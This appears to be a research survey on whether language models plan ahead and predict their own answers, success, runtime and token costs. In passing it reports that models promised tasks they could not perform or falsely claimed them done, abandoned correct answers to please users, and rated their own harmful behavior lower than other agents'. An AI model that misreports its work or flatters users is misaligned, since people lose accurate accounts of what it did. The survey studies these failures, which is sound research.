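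Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. They repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, and the effects were much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through the features that select an article.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because it is about to write "1". Smaller models could work out the number without using it to choose the verb before it, and so could still write "there are 1 dog".

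### Rhymes in Qwen-3

Couplets require a model to plan over a longer distance. The largest Qwen-3 model in these experiments completed a couplet with an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, but it began most second lines with little planning. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active. These features caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound needed for the rhyme.

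At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written under this intervention and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme more likely than the words of the original line did. While the intervention was still on, the model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line.

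The largest models had a few features that prepared a particular word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" in the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word in. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan in one kind of case at a time, rather than learning a general mechanism.

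### Information at the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with interventions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 (Google) and Llama-3 (Meta) families. In the largest model of each family, probes recovered information about the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words, although the rhymes were also about eight tokens away on average.

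To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran each model on pairs of lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. In a successful case, the model completed the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other word when researchers replaced the states at all layers (stages of processing) at once.

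| Model | States replaced at the last word (%) | States replaced at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which changing the internal state at the line break had a substantial effect. Replacing that state at layer 33 alone redirected the rhyme 63 percent of the time. Around layer 30, changes at the last word lost most of their effect and changes at the line break became effective, which suggests that the model had moved the information from the last word to the line break.

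Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, components that copy information between positions. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected the rhyme 57 percent of the time. That was about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

These percentages come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each, and the effect at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 percent across the pairs. Ma and Rui also say that more experiments are needed to tell whether Gemma-3-27B normally reads the rhyme from the line break or does so only when someone has put a different rhyme there.

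### Implicit planning in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found evidence of planning in all 23 open models they studied, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference at a single position in a new poem. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

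The test for backward planning removes the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second line. For example, one model completed a first line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model still tends to end the second line with a rhyme for "brick" after the first line and "trick" are removed, the remaining words must favor that rhyme. All the models passed this test more often than chance. Lines written under steering favored the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favored the original one.

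Some of this effect could come from subject matter. A first line ending in "rain" is likely to be about the weather, and a second line about the weather may end in "rain" or "drain" without any planning. Steering may also introduce subject matter, because it is based on averages over whole lines.

Maar and colleagues also steered models that were answering questions. When they pushed a model from an answer such as "eye" toward "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. This happened in all 23 models, including ones much smaller than the Qwen-3 model that reliably wrote "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's study. The two results are compatible because a planned word can shift the probability of an article in a small model without shifting it enough to make the model choose correctly most of the time.

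### A stricter test on poems and code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) give criteria for distinguishing planning from improvisation. They count a model as planning for a later word only if it has a feature that promotes that word in advance. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change something between that token and the later word, and remove the later word from the output. They count the model as improvising if the feature matters only immediately before the word.

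Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test. The features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the final step, where cues from the sound and meaning of the first line combined to select the word.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Asked to sort a list of pairs by their second item, it wrote a comma after the name of the list, leaving room for an instruction that would contain the number 1, which refers to the second item because programmers count from 0. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

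Of 60 programming tasks that the model had solved, 13 showed planning, 11 showed improvisation, and the rest did not fit either category clearly. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one of its failures, the earlier version prepared both the right token and a wrong one, then followed the wrong one. Suppressing the wrong token led it to the correct formula. A model can therefore plan and still fail because it has prepared the wrong token.

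### Why the conclusions differ

Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal, while Ma and Rui find an active planning site at the line break in only one model. Yet their measurements mostly agree. In both studies, changing the last word's hidden state redirects the rhyme in most models, and changing the line break does so in very few. (Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, the other model in which Maar and colleagues found a strong effect.)

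They disagree about what an effect at the last word means. At an early layer, changing the hidden state for "fright" into the one for "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so a model that ignored the rhyme until the end of the second line, and then looked back for it, would respond in the same way. The line break is more informative because it has no rhyme of its own, so any rhyme stored there must have been moved there before the second line began. But storing a rhyme early doesn't show that the model built the line toward it, which Ma and Rui did not test.

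The conflict over backward planning is harder to resolve, since Qwen-3 models passed Maar and colleagues' test and mostly failed Hanna and Ameisen's. This may be partly because Maar and colleagues' test can detect weaker effects. Suppose the wording of a line raises the chance of a particular rhyme from 5 to 15 percent when nothing else favors it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes such an increase easy to see. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme, and these stronger influences could easily hide a small effect of the wording.

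Nainani and colleagues' test looks for features that promote a specific later token, so it may miss other cases of planning. A model could fail the test if it prepared only a sound, such as "-ight", and shaped the line to suit that sound but chose the word later. For Qwen-3, the evidence seems to support clear planning over one or two words and weak shaping of whole lines.

### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

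Looking ahead is more useful in games, because a move without a good follow-up can lose. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network keeps a separate hidden state for each square. In some positions, altering the states for squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network proposed for the current turn. They also found attention heads that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy in positions with a single best line.

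Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences override look-ahead when the network chooses its move in these puzzles.

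Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban and found internal patterns that, according to Nainani and colleagues, encode the sequence of box moves needed for a solution. The network was trained without a separate search procedure or model of the game, so it had to learn any planning it did.

The chess network has to account for an opponent's replies, unlike a model writing a couplet. As with AlphaZero, nothing in these experiments suggests that the network represents its moves as its own.

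### From a line of verse to a task lasting hours

When a model prepares a word in advance, it predicts a specific action, which is the most detailed kind of self-prediction, but it predicts only that one action and leaves the words before it undecided. Preparing a rhyme sound is a less detailed prediction, because it narrows down the final word without choosing it. In both cases, the representation helps cause what it predicts, as an open-loop plan does.

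A model can prepare a word in advance without a concept of itself as the one who will write it. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the features for a planned "accountant" seem simply to represent the word, and are not specific to planning. Whether a model can report a word it has prepared is a separate question.

Writing a couplet differs from a task lasting hours partly because nothing unexpected happens between the two lines, so a word chosen at the line break will still be suitable eight tokens later. A programming agent can't choose its tenth command this way if the choice depends on the result of a test it hasn't run, so it needs a closed-loop plan. It may also need to estimate how likely it is to finish and how long that will take, but none of these experiments tested for such estimates. An agent can also write its plan down and reread it later, which reduces the need to hold the plan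 in hidden states.

Weak planning in couplets is equally poor evidence that larger systems cannot plan over long tasks. Most of these experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and in several of them planning increased with model size. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that ordinary training does little to reward planning backward. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" next. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own words, may reward planning more.

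## Tests of whether language models can predict their own answers and choices

Besides looking for predictions inside a language model, researchers can ask it what it would do. In the basic test, they describe a question to the model and ask for some property of the answer it would give, such as the answer's second character. They then ask the question itself in a separate run and compare the answer with the prediction. The second run doesn't include the prediction, so the prediction can't act as a commitment, as a person's stated plan can.

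A model can predict its own answer correctly without knowing anything about itself. If it predicts that its answer to a question about the capital of France would begin with P, another model that knows the capital could predict the same thing. Researchers therefore compare the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer, and with that of a second model predicting the first model's answers. A result is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model predicts its own answers more accurately than both.

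A forecast that fails this test can still be useful for planning. A student who knows that most students finish their essays late can start early, even if she has no special knowledge of herself. The generic forecast misleads her only where she differs from other students.

### Self-prediction and similarity between models

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of self-knowledge in models trained to predict their own answers. After training on examples of its own behavior, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted its answers correctly 48.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. When both models were trained on GPT-4o's behavior instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent at predicting its own answers and Llama scored 36.6 percent.

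The models predicted themselves poorly before this training, and afterwards they still failed when the answers were long. Self-prediction had no advantage on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The two predictors scored 74.5 and 76.5 percent.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for the advantage: a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Suppose a model predicts the second character of its answer by working out a good answer and reading off the character. It will be right about itself more often than about a model that learned from different data. But a third model that gives answers similar to the first model's could predict the first model just as well by the same method.

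One study tested 21 open models without any extra training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, it measured which sentence a model gave a higher probability and separately asked the model which was better. If models could introspect, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-copy, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The study found no such advantage. The correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and similarity between models accounted for the differences in correlation. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result.

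This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues' finding, because they had trained their models to predict their own behavior, and a preference between two sentences is not the same as a later answer. Song and her co-authors also accept that larger, closed models might do better. A stricter version of the 2024 test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a near-copy.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection should give a model more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same computation. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, was high or low. Models told to write a crazy sentence nearly always answered "high", and models told to write a factual one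 nearly always answered "low", whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. This matters for planning because, as in the cliff-walking task, the best route can depend on how often the agent will act at random.

### Predicting a word or a verdict

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a self-prediction advantage without special training. In one task, a model had to name the word at a given position in the answer it would give to an open-ended request, without writing anything else first. Of ten models, Llama 3.3 70B did best, with 60.4 percent correct, and the much larger Hermes 4 405B did worst, with 38.2 percent. These scores are hard to judge because the paper gives the range of word positions as 1 to 10 in one place and 1 to 3 in another, and the first few words are probably easier to predict.

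Another task used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, on which three other models had disagreed. A model reasoned about each dilemma ten times, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to the two actions. They also asked the model for an immediate "gut" answer and, separately, for a prediction of the verdict it would reach after reasoning. They measured the mismatch between the reasoned probabilities p and another set q as

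Σ p · ln(p / q),

which is 0 when the two sets are identical. For example, if a model gives the first action 40 percent after reasoning, a gut answer of 70 percent has a mismatch of about 0.19, and a prediction of 45 percent has one of about 0.005. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned verdicts than the gut answers were.

The model may have predicted its verdict without using any knowledge of itself. In a smaller model, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, and they suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model predicted its verdict partly by solving the problem better. This is expected under Bellman's equivalence when the later chooser has the same goals and ability as the planner.

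Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, this comparison does not control for similarity between models, so Song, Mahowald and Hu's explanation could also apply.

### Describing behavior across many situations

A planner may also need to know how it tends to act across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know this about themselves, using nine behavioral evaluations of six smaller models and three frontier ones. They measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, then asked it to predict those rates. For example, they asked each model how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many exam subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 percent for every subject.

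The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means predictions rise and fall exactly with behavior, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

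More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The average measured behavior of other models was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. A model shown its own record under other conditions reached a correlation of 0.19, while an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record.

Some of these evaluations could reveal little self-knowledge because most models find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in exam performance was specific to a model. That share was as high as 97 percent on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, but self-prediction was still weak. The models saw only the opening situation in those tests, so they may have failed because a long interaction is hard to forecast. When models were given the exact questions, their predictions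 still correlated weakly (0.12) with their own behavior after accounting for other models' behavior. This could reflect self-knowledge, or a general insight into the questions that the other models' behavior didn't capture.

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that, when working from a description, they predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A planner that relied on such forecasts would, like the naive planner, expect too few lapses.

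Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict the kind of behavior they had trained on, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described their earlier behavior. Ideal agents have a similar problem, because adding an agent's own policy to its hypotheses can change that policy.

These results are compatible with models being better at predicting single answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may compute a property of its answer while processing the question, and that training can teach it to report that property. A rate across hundreds of situations does not appear in any one computation, so a model would have to store it as a fact or estimate it from a record.

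### When a choice becomes fixed during reasoning

A model that reasons before acting may settle on a choice well before stating it. Researchers can test for this by cutting off the reasoning at many points and forcing an immediate answer.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked which move OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b preferred as it reasoned through a grid task, in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Over 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated a choice in the text, its preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier.

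Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found fewer changes in Qwen3-4B, a small model they tested on answering questions, writing search queries and selecting tools. Its forced answer changed in 32 percent of cases, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. It almost never changed its choice of tool.

A model's choice is easier to predict when it commits early, provided the predictor can force an answer before the reasoning ends. Qwen3-4B kept the answer it gave before any reasoning in 68 percent of cases. It could therefore forecast its choice fairly well by reporting that first answer, without any information about how it reasons. This method would work much less well in the grid, where gpt-oss-20b gave its eventual move an average probability of 35 percent during the first tenth of its reasoning, compared with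 25 percent for a random guess among four moves.

A stable preference also doesn't show that the model has finished deciding. Okcu and colleagues could identify when the preference had settled only by looking back over the completed reasoning. The preferred move had a 13 percent chance of changing by the next check early in the reasoning, and still had about a 2 percent chance in the last tenth.

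Choices several steps ahead also depend on what the agent finds along the way. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching documents. When its hidden states at the fourth step were more similar across runs, the runs tended to vary less in length (correlation −0.35). But similarity in the text the runs had retrieved was a stronger predictor (−0.63), and after accounting for it, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction. To predict its later steps, such an agent would largely have to predict what its searches will return.

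A classifier given hidden states from three partial runs of the same question could predict whether the agent's behavior on it would vary, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The forecast comes from an outside monitor, and an agent in the middle of a single run has no other runs to compare. The forecast also doesn't indicate whether the agent's answers are correct, since hidden states were about as similar on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right.

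Mehta and Datta also told the agent to commit to a strategy after a few steps. Its runs varied 28 percent less than with neutral text of the same length, but not significantly less than with no added text, and its answers were no more accurate.

### Promises that a deployment cannot keep

When an agent makes a promise, it predicts its own later action, and someone else may rely on that prediction. A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it may promise to remind someone to pay the rent tomorrow, even though it cannot do so. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested models on 293 requests of this kind in five setups with different tools. They counted a response as a failure if it promised something impossible, promised something possible without calling the necessary tool, or falsely claimed that the job was done.

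With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 percent of responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4 percent, but that figure should be treated with some caution because the model also judged the responses, including its own.

Introspection could not have prevented these failures, because nothing inside a model determines whether its deployment includes a scheduler. The model has to learn this from outside and apply it to itself. In setups where the open models could not do what the user asked, their failures fell by nearly half when Tang and colleagues added a few sentences about when the model runs and what it remembers.

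The same sentences made no difference when the model had a scheduler. A model could then have made its promise reliable by calling the scheduler, but every model in the study sometimes made the promise without doing so. Among the remedies that caused few needless refusals, the most effective was a separate program that checked each reply against the available tools and had faulty replies rewritten. A deployment can therefore partly make up for a model's poor knowledge of its own situation.

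### Self-predictions that a model cannot report

Models can be competent without describing themselves well, and greater competence doesn't seem to require a much better ability to describe one's own tendencies on request. The models in Song, Mahowald and Hu's study usually assigned higher probability to the grammatical sentence and usually chose it when asked, but the preferences measured in these two ways were barely correlated. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, frontier models were more capable than smaller ones but not detectably better at predicting their own behavior, though the data cannot rule out a small improvement.

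A model may still use self-predictions that it cannot report. Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared its rhyme in advance without having to describe what it was doing. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model could in principle introspect without showing it in its responses, as people who cannot speak or write presumably do.

Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic also show that internal states can influence what a model reports about itself. He added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In another experiment, he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply. Claude said the word was an accident when asked about it. But when he also added the pattern for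 "bread" to its hidden states before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude apparently used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

In these experiments, Claude reported on a present state or a recent output, not on a choice many steps ahead. To find out whether an agent uses a prediction of such a choice without reporting it, researchers would need an intervention like the ones on rhymes.

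## Tests of whether language-model agents can predict their success, time and cost

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(IK), for "probability that I know". A model estimates how likely it is to answer a question correctly, and researchers compare the estimate with the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure to agents as P(IS), for "probability that I succeed".

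An agent's success is harder to predict because it depends on a series of steps. To fix a bug, an agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and responds to the results. Slightly misjudging its reliability at each step can mean badly misjudging its chance of completing the task. An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has a 61 percent chance of getting all 50 steps right, but at 98 percent reliability the chance falls to 36 percent.

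Forecasts of success can have poor calibration or poor discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70 percent of the tasks it gives a 70 percent chance. An agent discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks it solves than to those it fails. The usual score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

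### Whether to attempt a task

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for success, loses 1 point for failure, and gets 0 for declining a task. An attempt with probability p of success earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so the agent should attempt the task when p is above 0.5.

An agent that states a 0.75 chance of success on every task but solves only 35 percent of them attempts everything and loses 0.30 points per task, or 30 points over 100 tasks. With a calibrated forecast of 0.35 for every task, it would decline them all and lose nothing. To earn anything, it also has to discriminate between tasks it is more and less likely to solve. If it solves half of the tasks 60 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, and can tell the two halves apart, it can attempt only the first half and earn 10 points.

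Users can correct for poor calibration more easily than for poor discrimination. An agent that gives itself a 0.95 chance of success on the first half of the tasks and 0.55 on the second may be badly overconfident, but a user who knows its record can let it attempt only tasks it rates above 0.75. If it gives 0.75 for every task, no threshold can separate the two halves.

The same error would be harmless if the reward for success were 3. Any chance of success above 0.25 would then justify an attempt, so the agent would be right to attempt every task.

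### Forecasts before single tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off the models' reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve a task in its chain of thought before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

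In a second experiment, a model chose whether to accept or decline each of nine contracts for Python tasks, offered one after another. It could see its earlier decisions and results. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Barkan and colleagues selected the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every contract. A model that predicted its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

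Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline more contracts, accepting about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. It had not become better at telling which contracts it would succeed at, so it must have profited by declining those it had already rated as less likely to succeed. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts and continued to earn about nothing. Every model remained somewhat overconfident, even after repeated failures.

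The models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated forecasts. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated probability of success was above a certain threshold and declined them when it was below. All the models were risk-averse, which explains how a small drop in confidence could change many decisions. For example, a model that requires a probability of 0.7 would accept a contract if its forecast were 0.75 but decline it if its forecast fell to 0.65.

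This is better evidence that a model uses its forecast than a forecast alone would be. However, the prompt asked for the probability and then the decision in the same reply. A model might follow a number it has just written but make no such forecast unless asked.

### Forecasts before and after long tasks

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. They asked for forecasts from a separate agent, built on the same model as the agent doing the task, that could read the files but not run code. Before the attempt, it saw the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it also saw the proposed solution. In one version, they told it to search for bugs before giving its forecast.

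The table shows average forecasts and discrimination scores.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Forecast before (%) | Forecast after (%) | Forecast after bug search (%) | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

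The agents distinguished successes from failures slightly better before seeing a solution than after, but the difference is uncertain. For Claude, the 95 percent interval is 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, an agent gave a 45 percent chance of success before the attempt because the solution needed a setting name that was hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewing agent then saw a neat solution and gave it an 82 percent chance, but it failed.

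Searching for bugs lowered the forecasts of all three models. GPT's forecasts fell about equally on successes and failures, so the search added no useful information. Rescaling its ordinary forecasts gave much better calibration. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more on failures, but with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

Asking a different model for a second opinion before the attempt would not have helped much. In 87 percent of cases, the three models agreed on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

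Because the forecasting agent is separate, these results measure how well a model judges another agent of its own kind. The working agent may have information about its attempt that does not appear in the solution.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to forecast their own success after every tool call as they worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they failed, so they got better at telling the two apart at first, but then became worse at it than when they started. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

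Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. The separate agent's average forecast of success for runs by Claude Opus 4.5 was 58 percent after it had seen a quarter of the run, 37 percent after half and 17 percent after three quarters. Its confidence fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones, so the decline did not help to identify failures.

Neither study tested why the trends differ. The studies used different Claude models and tasks, and one took forecasts from the working agent while the other took them from observers. A working agent knows what it intends to do next and can count on finishing, while an observer may judge the incomplete work as it stands. The later forecasts fit this explanation. Three quarters of the way through, observers gave Claude's runs a 17 percent chance of success, but reviewers who saw the finished solutions gave them 61 percent. Forecasts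 also rose from 47 to 73 percent for GPT and from 67 to 77 percent for Gemini. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking the working agent and an observer for forecasts at the same points in the same runs.

### Training an agent to forecast its outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely its current attempt was to succeed. The main part of the reward for a stated probability c was

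1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent maximizes this reward on average by stating its true probability of success. If that probability is 0.2, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.35.

In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent succeeded about 20 percent of the time both before and after training. The average gap between its stated probabilities and its success rate fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning that it usually fails. An agent that always stated its overall success rate would be well calibrated even if it couldn't distinguish the tasks it would complete from those it would fail.

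Over the first three steps, the agent's confidence also became better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, with its discrimination score rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. An agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. Among the 10 percent of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that came from successful attempts rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent.

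Hathidara compared different attempts at the same task to find out what the agent had learned. The agent had become better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but no better at recognizing which attempts at a given task were going wrong. The first ability helps an agent decide whether to start a task, while the second would help it decide whether to abandon an attempt and start again.

The method also worked when Hathidara repeated the training in a second environment, a set of text adventures called TextWorld, instead of moving the trained agent there. In TextWorld, the agent did become better at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the first three steps, but not over the whole attempt.

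The early steps matter because a forecaster can learn that an agent still working after many steps is probably failing, without knowing anything else about the agent. In an earlier experiment with recorded attempts, training raised discrimination in three environments to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. A predictor given only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80.

### Forecasts of runtime

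An agent's runtime depends partly on facts that it cannot observe while writing. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. An agent cannot discover such facts by introspection, just as the chatbots that promised reminders could not discover that they had no scheduler.

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models typically underestimated, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the actual times at 0.55 and GPT-4o's at 0.35, while the open models' estimates did not correlate significantly.

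GPT-5 may have based its answers on how hard each task sounded. In 11 pairs of tasks where the one labeled harder took less time, it picked the slower task only twice.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that newer agents predict their runtime better on longer tasks. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on 222 tasks, including programming, web research and office work. Each agent forecast its runtime, then did the task in a separate run with no time limit.

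| Agent | Median forecast (minutes) | Median runtime (minutes) | Forecasts that were too high (%) | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 | 83 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 10 | 66 | 2.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 13 | 63 | 2.6 |

Unlike the thesis students, who underestimated how long they would take, these agents usually overestimated it. Their forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the real times, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones. Sol's forecasts were about three times the real times on average. Dividing them by three would remove the average bias but leave the errors on individual tasks.

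Keeping to a requested time is a separate skill from forecasting runtime. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work for a particular length of time, Astra finished within 5 percent of it in 63 percent of runs, Sol in 39 percent and Fable in 4 percent. Astra was typically off by a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 when it forecast its own runtime. An agent can check a clock as it works, so it doesn't need to predict how long each step will take.

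Astra can also use up the remaining time by waiting. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it explicitly slept after apparently finishing, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work.

### Forecasts of token use

Users usually pay for agents by the token, including the tokens an agent reads. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to inspect each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and forecast how many tokens they would use. The highest correlation between forecasts and actual use was 0.39, so a straight-line fit to those forecasts would explain only about 15 percent of the variation in use. All the models systematically underestimated how many tokens they would use.

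The models' forecasts may not have accounted for how often an agent rereads the same text. At each call, the model processes the whole history again. If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the history grows to 100,000 tokens, but the agent has processed about 2.55 million in total. This would fit the finding by Bai and colleagues that the models underestimated input tokens the most, with forecasts that stayed low even when actual use reached millions.

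Part of the error is unavoidable because token use varies even when the same model repeats the same task. Across four attempts, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many, on average, as the run that used the fewest. Expert ratings of difficulty were also only weakly related to token use. To make their forecasts, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 used more than twice as many tokens as they used on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many.

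Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, instead trained a small statistical model on records of earlier runs. It predicts how many more calls the agent will make and how much the history will grow, and counts the added text again in every later call. The predictor itself does not call a language model.

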